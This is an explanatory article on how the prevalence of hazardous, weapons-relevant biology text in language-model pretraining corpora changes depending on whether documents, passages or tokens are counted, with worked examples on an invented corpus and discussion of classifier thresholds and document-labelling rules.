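# Counting Hazardous Text in Training Data by Document, Passage or Token

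## What a prevalence figure counts

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus. Some of that text could help a person build a biological weapon. Developers who want to keep such knowledge out of a model try to find and delete the hazardous text before training. To plan this work, they need to estimate the prevalence of hazardous text as a percentage of the corpus. That percentage depends heavily on whether researchers count documents, passages or tokens.

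A hypothetical virology paper has 60 paragraphs and 12,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). One methods paragraph of 300 tokens is hazardous, and the rest is ordinary virology. Three researchers who agree about every sentence in the paper could still record it differently. One who counts documents would record one hazardous document. One who counts passages would record one hazardous passage and 59 harmless ones, and one who counts tokens would record 300 hazardous tokens and 11,700 harmless ones.

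### Documents, passages and tokens

In this field, a document is one stored record in the corpus, such as a web page, abstract, paper or book. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of hazardous biology if they removed the relevant documents before training. They trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more that leaned towards instructive and specialist material. According to EleutherAI's plain-language summary of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, they screened over 400 million documents. The average document was therefore 1,400 tokens long or slightly less, and the virology paper is eight or nine times that length.

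It can be hard to tell where one document ends and the next begins. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, set criteria for its own studies of text in *Content Analysis*, a 1996 manual. A document should be physically separable, as small as possible and self-contained. A letter meets these criteria, but a file folder does not, because it holds smaller items that would qualify by themselves. Most books could count as single documents, but an edited volume with a different author for each chapter seemed more like several. GAO advised evaluators to decide based on the purpose of the study.

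People who assemble a pretraining corpus rarely have a hazard count in mind, and how they divide text into records depends partly on how it happened to be collected. A book scanned as one file becomes one record, but the same book taken from a website that shows one page at a time becomes several hundred. A virology paper taken from an index of abstracts lacks its methods section, so it adds a virology document with nothing hazardous in it. If the collector has the full text, the paper is one hazardous record when stored whole, but only one record in five is hazardous when its five sections are stored separately. Document prevalence can therefore change when the same text is divided differently.

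Researchers who study the content of texts tend to avoid units as large as a book. According to *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023), a methods paper for the humanities and social sciences, a whole book can be one data point for counting pages or authors, but researchers interested in what the book says will more likely compare paragraphs or sentences.

A passage is a contiguous stretch of a document. It may be a paragraph, which the author marked off, or a chunk of fixed length. Fixed-length chunks are convenient because a program can cut any text into them without understanding it. The communication scholar Krippendorff (2014) warned about such convenient units in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*. Book pages and 30-second intervals of a talk show are easy to separate and count, and they seem objective, but topics do not begin and end with pages, and a 30-second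 cut can separate a question from its answer.

The same problem arises with the virology paper, which splits into 24 chunks of 500 tokens. Depending on where the cuts fall, the hazardous paragraph lies inside one chunk or straddles two, so the paper has one hazardous passage or two. With a random starting point, the paragraph straddles two chunks about six times in ten. Each chunk then holds only part of the paragraph, which a labeller may fail to recognise as hazardous. A passage figure therefore means little unless the researcher states the passage length.

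Tokens are the smallest unit, the pieces of text that a model processes and predicts one at a time. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same paragraph into somewhat different numbers of them. Because the same tokenizer splits the whole corpus, the choice of tokenizer changes the hazardous share much less than the raw count.

### A fraction with two units

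Prevalence is a fraction, and both its numerator and its denominator need a unit. Document prevalence is the number of documents labelled hazardous, under some stated rule, divided by the number of documents. Passage prevalence divides hazardous passages by all passages. Token prevalence is the share of all tokens that lie inside hazardous text. If the virology paper were the entire corpus, the figures would be these:

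| Unit counted | Hazardous | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Paragraphs | 1 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 500-token chunks | 1 or 2 | 24 | 4.2% or 8.3% |
| Tokens | 300 | 12,000 | 2.5% |

Most records in real corpora are harmless, which lowers the document, passage and token figures, but the three can still differ by more than a factor of ten.

The removed-token share is the fraction of a corpus's tokens lost when a developer deletes every flagged document whole. It resembles token prevalence because both are fractions of tokens, but it counts every token in a flagged document, not only the hazardous ones. For the virology paper, the removed-token share is 100% and the token prevalence is 2.5%.

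Writers easily leave out the unit when they report a prevalence figure. O'Brien and colleagues report that their simplest filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main training text and 9.36% from the smaller second set. EleutherAI's summary says the filter removes about 10% of "training data". Someone who read only the summary could take that to mean a tenth of the tokens, which would be right only if flagged documents were of average length, and longer documents have more chances to contain whatever a filter looks for.

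### Classifiers, thresholds and their errors

Nobody can read 400 million documents, so researchers label the text with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each unit is to be hazardous. They pick a threshold, and the classifier flags every unit that scores above it.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then scored the remaining documents, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The team had trained this classifier on 198,184 example documents, including papers that experts had labelled. Both steps targeted proxy knowledge, which is biology related to weapons work but harmless enough to study in the open.

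On the second training set, the team's keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When the classifier checked the documents the list had flagged, it cleared nearly half of them, and the share removed fell to 4.96%. The corpus and the unit were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the rule for flagging. Neither number measures the prevalence of hazardous text, because the team deliberately erred towards removing too much.

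A classifier's precision is the share of the units it flags that are hazardous, and its recall is the share of all hazardous units that it flags. Suppose a corpus holds 800 hazardous documents, and a classifier flags 1,000 documents, of which 600 are hazardous. Its precision is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, and its recall is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Reporting the 1,000 flags as the number of hazardous documents would overstate that number by 25%. The number of flags equals the number of hazardous documents only when precision and recall are equal.

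Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, and lowering it does the reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, set their threshold where F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was highest. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models of the size they could train are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

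Precision and recall, like prevalence, have to be counted in some unit. If a classifier flags the whole virology paper, its precision is 100% when counted in documents but 2.5% when counted in tokens, because only 300 of the paper's 12,000 tokens are hazardous. Recall is 100% either way. Rathi and Radford's main complaint about filtering by document is that the filter must throw out a large amount of harmless text to catch a short unwanted stretch.

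### What the labeller draws, labels and reads

Social scientists faced these problems long before language models existed. Content analysis is their method for turning texts into data they can count. Krippendorff, who wrote its standard textbook, distinguishes three units that careless researchers confuse. Card's *Content Analysis*, a lesson for a public-health course at Simon Fraser University, explains them with interviews and newspaper articles. The sampling unit is the piece of text that a researcher draws from the full collection, such as one article. The recording unit is the piece that receives the label, such as the whole article or one sentence. The context unit is the surrounding text that the labeller may consult before deciding.

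The sampling, recording and context units can all differ in the virology paper. A researcher draws documents at random from the corpus, including this paper, so the sampling unit is the paper. A labeller marks each paragraph as hazardous or harmless, so the recording unit is the paragraph. The methods paragraph refers to a strain by an abbreviation and to a procedure "as described above". Whether the paragraph is hazardous depends on what the strain and procedure are, so the labeller has to read back through the methods section. That section is the context unit, but the label applies only to the paragraph.

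If a study doesn't specify any one of these, its percentage can be read in several ways. Card points out that labelling whole transcripts and labelling sentences can give different answers to what sounds like the same question, purely because of the method. GAO's evaluators once ran focus groups on women's work in the military, and in part of the analysis they recorded only whether a group had voiced any positive or negative view of how women did their jobs, so a group with one complaint counted the same as a group with twenty. A document count likewise gives the virology paper, with its one hazardous paragraph, the same weight as a manual that is hazardous throughout.

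Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, note that the recording unit, which they call the coding unit, can be no larger than the sampling unit. Suppose a paper and its supplement are hazardous only when read together, but a collector has stored them as separate records. A study that draws and labels single records will count neither. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova add that the smaller the piece of text being judged, the more a labeller needs the text around it.

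Tokens are the extreme case, because hardly any word is hazardous by itself. Most of the 300 tokens in the methods paragraph are words like "the" and "sample". They count as hazardous only because someone judged the whole paragraph hazardous, so any mistake in judging the larger text carries over to the token figure.

Extraneous material in an overly large unit can mislead both human and machine labellers, according to Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*. A single verdict on the whole text would therefore be simpler but could be less reliable, even from language models, which now do much of this labelling and can take in millions of tokens at once. Separating the recording unit from the context unit reduces the problem, because a labeller can read widely and still judge a small piece of text. *Cortex* (2026), a description of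 software for qualitative research, defines the right context as the stretch of text that best clarifies the exact meaning of the labelled piece, and recommends testing both units on small samples before the main labelling begins.

### Two uses for one number

Developers want a prevalence figure for two purposes, which call for different counts. The first is to predict what a filter will delete. Filters differ in how much text they delete at a time. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* deletes whole documents, so it would remove all 12,000 tokens of the virology paper, including 11,700 about ordinary virology. A developer worried about that loss needs to know how many documents the filter will flag and how long they are.

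The other purpose is to predict what a model could learn if the text stayed in. For this, the 300 tokens matter most, along with any context needed to understand them. Rathi and Radford argue from earlier research that models can pick up abilities from short runs of tokens inside documents about something else, so a model could still learn from a single hazardous paragraph in a long paper.

Two corpora of equal size can have the same document prevalence but very different amounts of hazardous text. If one contains a hundred papers like the virology paper and the other contains a hundred manuals of the same length that are hazardous throughout, a perfect document filter would delete 1.2 million tokens from each. But the papers contain 30,000 hazardous tokens in total, while the manuals contain 1.2 million, forty times as many. A token count would show this difference, but it wouldn't determine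 how much text a document filter would delete. Three manuals of 10,000 tokens each would also contain 30,000 hazardous tokens, and the filter would delete only those 30,000, compared with 1.2 million for the hundred papers.

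## Computing one corpus's prevalence in each unit

A researcher who has labelled a corpus can compute the prevalence of hazardous text by document, passage and token from a few totals. Suppose the corpus has N documents, which together contain T tokens and split into M passages of a stated length. Suppose too that a document counts as hazardous if any passage in it is hazardous. Real classifiers make errors, particularly on long documents, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if we assume the labels are perfect.

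Let n be the number of hazardous documents, m the number of hazardous passages and H the number of hazardous tokens. Let D be the number of tokens of any kind, hazardous or harmless, inside the n hazardous documents. The four figures are:

- document prevalence = n ÷ N
- passage prevalence = m ÷ M
- token prevalence = H ÷ T
- removed-token share = D ÷ T

D includes H, so the removed-token share is never lower than the token prevalence. The two are equal only if every token in every hazardous document is hazardous. Document prevalence can be higher or lower than the removed-token share.

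### An invented corpus

This example uses an invented corpus of a million documents, made up of 970,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each, 29,000 research papers of 8,000 tokens each and 1,000 books of 150,000 tokens each. Two hundred of the web pages contain a hazardous stretch of 500 tokens. Among the papers, 580 contain one hazardous methods paragraph of 300 tokens. One hundred of the books contain two hazardous passages of 300 tokens each, many pages apart.

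| | Web pages | Papers | Books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 970,000 | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens | 970 million | 232 million | 150 million | 1,352 million |
| Hazardous documents | 200 | 580 | 100 | 880 |
| Hazardous tokens | 100,000 | 174,000 | 60,000 | 334,000 |
| Tokens in hazardous documents | 200,000 | 4,640,000 | 15,000,000 | 19,840,000 |

Document prevalence is 880 out of a million, or 0.088%. The corpus splits into 2,704,000 passages of 500 tokens. If each hazardous stretch falls inside a single passage, each hazardous page or paper contains one hazardous passage and each hazardous book contains two. That makes 980 hazardous passages, a passage prevalence of 0.036%. Token prevalence is 334,000 out of 1.352 billion, or 0.025%. A filter that deleted the 880 documents whole would remove 19.84 million tokens, a removed-token share of 1.47%. That is about 17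 times the document prevalence and 59 times the token prevalence.

Books cause most of the gap. They make up 11% of the hazardous documents and contain 18% of the hazardous tokens, but they account for 76% of the tokens deleted. The filter deletes 250 tokens in total for every hazardous token it removes from a book, compared with 27 for a paper and 2 for a web page. Rathi and Radford object to this waste in document filtering.

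Within each source, the filter deletes the same percentage of documents as of tokens. All the papers are the same length, for example, so deleting 2% of them deletes 2% of their tokens. The filter deletes 0.02% of the web pages and 10% of the books. The choice of unit matters only when a researcher averages the three sources, because document prevalence weights each source by its share of documents, while the removed-token share weights it by its share of tokens. Books are 0.1% of documents and 11% of tokens.

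### Two identities

Document prevalence and the removed-token share differ only because of length. The tokens in hazardous documents, D, equal n times the mean length of those documents. The tokens in the corpus, T, equal N times the mean length of all documents. Dividing one by the other gives:

removed-token share = document prevalence × (mean length of flagged documents ÷ mean length of all documents)

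In the invented corpus, flagged documents average 22,545 tokens, which is 16.7 times the average of 1,352 for all documents. Multiplying the document prevalence of 0.088% by 16.7 gives a token prevalence of 1.47%.

A similar step leads from the removed-token share to token prevalence. H ÷ T equals D ÷ T multiplied by H ÷ D, and H ÷ D is the fraction of the flagged text that is hazardous:

token prevalence = removed-token share × hazardous fraction of the flagged text

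Here the hazardous fraction is 334,000 out of 19.84 million, or 1.68%, and 1.47% × 1.68% is 0.025%.

The length identity holds even when a filter flags the wrong documents, as long as "document prevalence" means the share of documents flagged. The identity for token prevalence holds only if every hazardous token lies inside a flagged document. If the filter misses some hazardous documents, the product includes only the hazardous tokens in flagged documents.

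Combining the two identities shows when token prevalence will be lower than document prevalence. The mean document length of the flagged text cancels, which leaves:

token prevalence = document prevalence × (mean hazardous tokens per flagged document ÷ mean length of all documents)

The 880 hazardous documents contain an average of 380 hazardous tokens each, which is 28% of the corpus's average document length of 1,352 tokens, so token prevalence is 28% of document prevalence. Token prevalence would instead be about nine times document prevalence if the hazardous documents were 12,000-token manuals, hazardous throughout, in a corpus with the same average document length.

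The length identity applies to any subset of a corpus, hazardous or not. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) applied the same ratio to 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Common Crawl stored only about the first million bytes of each file, which cut off 23.06% of the PDFs. The affected PDFs contained 2.74 times as much text as the average, so they held 63% of all the text. PDFs of more than 50 pages were 5% of the documents and 54% of the text, while PowerPoint files were 2.24% of the documents and only 0.82% of the text.

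O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the documents from their main training set. Those documents held 16.8% of the tokens if they were twice as long as the average document, or 4.2% if they were half as long.

### How long real documents are

The lengths in the invented corpus are close to averages in real collections. Few dataset papers publish a mean length for each source, but most publish total tokens and total documents, and dividing tokens by documents gives the mean.

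*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives such totals for web pages and two kinds of research paper. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) collected the public websites of German universities, including their PDFs. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They list each source's size in bytes, which converts to tokens at about four bytes per token. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed about a million volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard Library.

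| Kind of document | Collection | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Common Crawl pages in *Olmo 3* | 840 |
| Web page | University sites, Idahl and colleagues | 2,060 |
| Abstract | arXiv abstracts, Kandpal and colleagues | 240 |
| Full paper | arXiv papers in *Olmo 3* | 5,400 |
| Full paper | Science PDFs in *Olmo 3* | 9,600 |
| Full paper | PubMed Central, Kandpal and colleagues | 9,800 |
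| Digitised book | Library of Congress, Kandpal and colleagues | 88,000 |
| Digitised book | Project Gutenberg, Kandpal and colleagues | 91,000 |
| Digitised book | Harvard Library, Cargnelutti and colleagues | 231,000 |

The invented web page, paper and book each fall within the range for their kind. The book figures are the least certain. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran several tokenizers on the Harvard collection, which includes books in more than 250 languages. The average volume was 231,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 290,000 with another. These averages include the about 7% of volumes that have no usable text, so the average volume with text is somewhat longer.

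The length identity requires mean lengths, not medians, although dataset papers often quote medians. In the university collection, the median web page has 337 tokens, about a sixth of the mean. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) gives medians of 244 tokens for one web corpus and 77,297 for a corpus of books. The gap between median and mean is even wider for some official documents: in *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a collection of mostly government and legal text, UK legislation has a median of 2,493 tokens per item and a mean of 32,675. A few very long documents raise the mean, and a filter that flags one of them removes the whole document.

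*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the longest document in two widely used corpora, the Pile and RedPajama, was an encyclopedia of the social sciences stored as a single 28-million-token record. Adding a record of that length with one hazardous paragraph to the invented corpus would leave document prevalence at 0.088% but raise the removed-token share from 1.47% to 3.5%.

### Changing the example

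Each row below shows the invented corpus with one change. In every row, passages are 500 tokens long and each hazardous stretch falls inside one passage.

| Version | Document prevalence | Passage prevalence | Token prevalence | Removed-token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.088% | 0.036% | 0.025% | 1.47% |
| Books cut into 15 chapters | 0.097% | 0.036% | 0.025% | 0.51% |
| Books cut into 300 pages | 0.075% | 0.036% | 0.025% | 0.37% |
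| All hazardous text in web pages | 0.088% | 0.033% | 0.025% | 0.065% |
| Papers of two lengths | 0.088% | 0.036% | 0.025% | 1.66% |
| Papers repeated, most books dropped | 0.32% | 0.078% | 0.048% | 1.32% |

If the corpus stores each book as 15 chapters of 10,000 tokens, it gains 14,000 records. The two hazardous passages in a book fall in different chapters, so 100 hazardous books become 200 hazardous chapters, and document prevalence rises by about a tenth. (If both passages fell in the same chapter, it would drop slightly, to 0.087%.) The removed-token share falls by two-thirds, because the filter now deletes 20,000 tokens from each hazardous book and keeps the other 130,000. If the corpus stores every page separately, the filter deletes even fewer tokens. Document prevalence also falls, because nearly all of the 300,000 page records are harmless.

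Real corpora store books in all these ways. Kandpal and colleagues' records from the Library of Congress are whole books. Their records from PressBooks, a catalogue of just over 8,000 open-access books, number about 107,000, or roughly 13 per book. Their 42 million records from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital library of natural history, average about 570 tokens. The scanned pages in the Harvard collection average about 630, so the natural-history records are probably single pages. For each record it removed, a filter run on all three sources would delete a whole book from the Library of Congress, something like a chapter from PressBooks and probably a page from the Biodiversity Heritage Library.

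**Changing the passage length.** When text is cut into passages of L tokens at random places, a hazardous stretch of h tokens overlaps 1 + (h − 1) ÷ L passages on average. For example, a 300-token paragraph overlaps about 1.6 passages of 500 tokens. The next table compares random cuts with cuts that split the hazardous text among as few passages as possible.

| Passage length | Passages in the corpus | Prevalence, luckiest cuts | Prevalence, random cuts |
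|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 13,520,000 | 0.025% | about 0.03% |
| 500 tokens | 2,704,000 | 0.036% | about 0.06% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,352,000 | 0.072% | about 0.09% |
| 8,000 tokens | 1,018,000 | 0.096% | about 0.10% |

The 0.036% in the original example is thus a best case. Cutting the same text without regard to its paragraphs would give a figure more than 50% higher. Passages of a single token would give exactly the token prevalence. As passages grow, most pages and papers become single passages, and the figure approaches document prevalence and can even exceed it. At 8,000 tokens per passage, the corpus has 2% more passages than documents but 11% more hazardous passages than hazardous documents, because each hazardous book counts as two hazardous passages.

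All these lengths are realistic. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, used software to divide the Harvard books by topic into 1.39 billion paragraphs, averaging about 156 tokens, and 297 million larger sections, averaging about 730. At the long end, developers commonly train models on windows of 8,192 tokens. Freeburg calculates that *Moby-Dick*, at about 283,000 tokens, would reach a model as 35 fragments.

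**Making the hazardous documents shorter than average.** Suppose all 880 hazardous documents are web pages, with the same 334,000 hazardous tokens spread among them. Document prevalence and token prevalence do not change, so those two figures alone cannot distinguish this corpus from the previous one. But a web page has 1,000 tokens and the average document has 1,352, so the length ratio drops from 16.7 to 0.74. The removed-token share falls to 0.065%, below document prevalence, and the filter deletes 880,000 tokens instead of 19.84 million.

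Scientific documents can be longer or shorter than a corpus's average document, depending on whether the corpus holds full papers or only abstracts. In the Pile, which contained both, a full biomedical paper from PubMed Central averaged about 31,000 bytes, a PubMed abstract about 1,300 and a document in the whole corpus about 4,200, based on the totals in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). If a filter flagged only full papers of average length, the share of tokens removed would be more than seven times the share of documents flagged. If it flagged only abstracts, the share of tokens removed would be about a third of the share of documents flagged.

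A source's name does not establish what kind of record it supplies, such as an abstract or a full paper. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) note in *Common Corpus* that general web crawls mostly collect web pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, while their own collection concentrated on PDFs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier Olmo model, lists 58.6 billion tokens in 38.8 million documents for peS2o, a collection of academic papers. That is about 1,500 tokens per document, too few for most full papers. The version of peS2o that Kandpal and colleagues filtered for open licences averages about 7,500 tokens per document.

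The original example gives every paper the same length, which probably understates the gap between the document and token figures. Suppose instead that half the papers have 2,000 tokens and half have 14,000, which keeps the mean at 8,000. If a hazardous paragraph is equally likely to appear anywhere in the papers' text, the long papers will contain seven-eighths of them. The 580 hazardous papers then average 12,500 tokens, and the share of tokens removed rises to 1.66%, while the other figures stay the same. Multiplying the number of flagged papers by the mean length of all papers would underestimate the number of tokens deleted from papers by more than a third.

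Developers rarely train on a corpus exactly as they store it, because they repeat some sources and use only part of others. Kandpal and colleagues trained one of their models on six copies of their peS2o papers but only a quarter of their Library of Congress text. Applying the same weights to the invented corpus gives six copies of every paper and keeps one book in four. Document prevalence almost quadruples, to 0.32%, because papers include more hazardous documents than any other source. Token prevalence nearly doubles. The removed-token share falls slightly, to 1.32%, because relative to the larger corpus, the extra copies of hazardous papers add fewer removed tokens than the missing books take away. A prevalence figure for the stored corpus can therefore be several times too low for the text used in training, even if every label is correct.

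## Labelling long documents

The calculations so far assumed that every label was right. But a classifier only scores text, and the researcher needs a rule for turning one or more scores into a label for the document. Most rules produce the same label for a short web page, but they can produce opposite labels for a book. For example, a virology textbook of 150,000 tokens might be harmless except for one hazardous methods paragraph of 300 tokens, or 0.2% of the text. Some of the rules that developers use would delete the whole textbook, and others would keep all of it, including the hazardous paragraph.

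### Judging the document as a whole

The simplest rule is to label a document by its topic. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models, again as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model sort 50,000 web documents into five subjects and told it to judge each document by what it was about, not by the words it used. On 300 documents that they labelled by hand, the model's labels reached an F1 of 0.89.

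A topic rule works reasonably well for medicine, because a document about medicine usually contains medical knowledge throughout. But it would classify the textbook as virology with or without the hazardous paragraph. The rule would therefore keep the textbook if the developer wants to keep ordinary virology, and remove it if the developer wants all virology gone.

A classifier can also score a whole document for harmfulness instead of topic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their most accurate classifier was a large language model prompted with written rules, which reached an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the full corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that reached 0.94. But they had no labelled documents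 to test on, so they had a language model write some by answering harmful and harmless exam questions. Such answers are probably short and stick to one subject, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would handle a textbook with one harmful paragraph. Chen and colleagues suspected that real documents differed from the synthetic ones, because adding the top-scoring classifier to their filter made the filter worse.

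Many classifiers cannot process a whole book. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a guide to models that turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings, warns that these models discard everything past their input limit without notifying the user. A long document's label may then describe only its first page. *ItColBERT* (2026), which describes a search model for Italian, reports that every document in one test collection exceeded the models' 512-token limit, so the models processed only 20.2% of the collection's text.

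With a limit of 512 tokens, a classifier would read 0.3% of the virology textbook, probably the title page and some of the table of contents. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it would read 5.5%. If the hazardous paragraph were equally likely to be anywhere in the book, the longer window would have about a 1 in 19 chance of containing it.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested a longer window on a classifier that detects hate, self-harm, sexual content and other harms in web pages, but not hazardous biology. Doubling the window from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. A small gain is unsurprising because many web pages nearly fit in the shorter window, but even the longer window would cover only 0.7% of the textbook. The scores also measure agreement with labels from a prompted GPT-4o, which reached an F1 of only 0.83 against human experts.

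### Counting terms

A program can search a book of any length for listed words with very little computation. The strictest rule removes a document for a single match. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the team that built C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every document containing any word from a list of obscenities.

O'Brien and colleagues built the list for their two-match rule by having a language model extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as proxy knowledge. The model then checked whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms that were common enough in the proxy papers relative to general biology papers. Many of the terms are ordinary in biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The textbook would contain two of them within a few pages, even without its hazardous paragraph.

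Longer documents are more likely to reach a fixed count of listed terms, even when they are about other subjects. Suppose listed terms turn up at random in harmless text, once every 10,000 tokens on average. The chance of finding at least two is 0.5% in a web page of 1,000 tokens, 19% in a paper of 8,000 tokens and nearly 100% in a book of 150,000.

The keyword rule caught 98% of the proxy documents in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Its precision was 58% on a test set built from the expert-labelled papers and 44% after they added web documents. Both precision figures are probably higher than the rule would achieve on the web, where proxy documents are far rarer than in the test sets. The team also had a language model label a sample of about 75,000 web documents with two or more listed terms. By their published totals, it judged only 11% to be proxy documents, which is a better guide to the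 rule's precision on the web. This low precision matters less if a second classifier checks the flagged documents, as in the team's two-stage filter.

Dividing the number of matches by the length of the document creates the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues tried such a rule, scoring each document by the density of names associated with harmful content. If the hazardous paragraph contains six listed names, a 1,000-token web page containing it has six per thousand tokens, while the textbook has 0.04. A threshold of one per thousand would flag the page and keep the textbook. Combining the density rule with their fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

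### Averaging over passages

Researchers can label a whole book with a short-window classifier by splitting the book into pieces and averaging the results. Glarou and Jaggi did this to label their full corpus. They split each document into chunks, embedded each chunk and averaged the embeddings. They then applied logistic regression, which computes the log-odds that the document is medical as a weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged embedding. Averaging the embeddings therefore gives the same answer as averaging the log-odds of the chunks.

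A single hazardous passage barely changes the average score of a long document. Suppose a textbook has 300 passages, and a classifier gives the hazardous one a 99.3% chance of being hazardous and every other one a 0.67% chance. In log-odds, these are +5 and −5, and the average over the book is −4.97, or 0.69%. No practical threshold could distinguish that from a book with no hazardous passages. In a web page with two passages, one of each kind, the average would be 50%.

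Chen and colleagues tested another method that relies on averaging. They trained one model on harmful documents and flagged text that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They measured prediction with perplexity, which is based on the average error per token, so the hazardous paragraph would account for 0.2% of the textbook's score.

A model that reads a long document all at once can lose a short passage in a similar way. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in search engines that store one embedding per document. In one test, a system had to find the document containing a particular short piece of information. For 4,000-token documents, encoding the whole document worked as well as encoding it in chunks and averaging the embeddings. For 32,000-token documents, encoding the whole document ranked the right one first only 8% of the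 time, while averaging over chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens did so more than 64% of the time.

Averaging worked much better in those search tests than it would for the textbook. The right document only had to score higher than the other documents, and almost everything else in the test documents was irrelevant to the query. For a hazard filter to flag the textbook, its score has to exceed a fixed threshold, and the hazardous paragraph is surrounded by virology that resembles it.

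### Flagging on any passage

Another way to combine passage scores is to use only the highest. This any-passage rule flags a document if any passage scores above the threshold, so the other 299 passages of the textbook cannot dilute the hazardous passage's score.

O'Brien and colleagues applied this rule in the second stage of their filter. Their classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT model, could read 8,192 tokens at a time. They split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

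The textbook would reach this stage because it contains many listed terms, and the filter would split it into 19 chunks. The hazardous paragraph would make up less than 4% of its chunk, so it would still be somewhat diluted, but the low threshold would help compensate. If that chunk scored above 0.0105, the filter would delete the entire book. O'Brien and colleagues' results provide little evidence of how well this works on books. The documents in their second training set averaged about 560 tokens, so at most 7% of them can have been too long for a single chunk.

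Mendu and colleagues used the same rule when they tested Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments. They cut web pages into 500-character chunks and flagged any page whose highest-scoring chunk exceeded 0.4. Precision was 80% and recall 51%. The tool's training probably lowered recall more than the rule did, because it mainly covered hate, sexual content and bias, while the test also included other harms.

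**How errors add up.** The any-passage rule gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. Let *f* be the probability that it wrongly flags a harmless passage. It then passes a harmless passage with probability 1 − *f*. If errors are independent, it passes all *k* passages of a harmless document with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The probability of wrongly flagging the document is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

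When this probability is small, it is close to *k* times *f*. The table applies the formula to the harmless documents in the invented million-document corpus, with *f* at 0.1% and passages of 500 tokens.

| | Passages each | Chance of a false flag | Documents wrongly deleted | Tokens wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2 | 0.2% | 1,939 | 1.9 million |
| Papers | 16 | 1.6% | 451 | 3.6 million |
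| Books | 300 | 26% | 233 | 35.0 million |

A classifier that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless passages would thus wrongly flag a quarter of all harmless books. The filter would wrongly delete 2,623 documents, three times the number of hazardous ones. The wrongly deleted documents hold about 41 million tokens, or 3% of the corpus, and 86% of those tokens come from books. To lower the error rate for harmless books to 0.2%, the rate for web pages, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless passage in 150,000.

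Splitting a document into shorter passages makes at least one false flag more likely unless the error rate falls too. A 500-character chunk holds roughly 125 tokens, so the textbook would have 1,200 chunks. With *f* still at 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag would be 70%.

The same arithmetic complicates audits of real corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* counted a document as toxic if a classifier flagged any sentence in it. This rule labelled 5.75% of C4 as toxic, compared with 0.01% using a word list. The paper suggests that the classifier may have caught subtler toxic language that C4's own word filter missed. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.3% of sentences would label almost the same share of 20-sentence documents as toxic, even if none contained toxic text.

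Recall is higher for documents that contain several hazardous passages. If a classifier catches 80% of hazardous passages and its errors are independent, it flags 96% of documents with two such passages. It can also flag a hazardous document because it mistakes a harmless passage for a hazardous one. At an *f* of 0.1%, it would flag the textbook 85% of the time, although it recognises the hazardous paragraph only 80% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, it would miss that paragraph and flag the book for something harmless, which a test that checks only document labels would count as a success.

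Developers can avoid the compounding by labelling only the passage, not the whole document. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open training corpus whose developers ran toxicity classifiers on individual sentences and removed only those that scored above a threshold. With this approach, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of passages would remove the same share of harmless text, 0.1%, from a book as from a web page.

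The formula assumes that errors on different pages of a book are independent. In practice they cluster, because passages in the same book share an author, a subject and a vocabulary. A classifier that mistakes one page of a vaccine manual for hazardous text will probably do the same on other pages, while it may not flag a single page of a novel.

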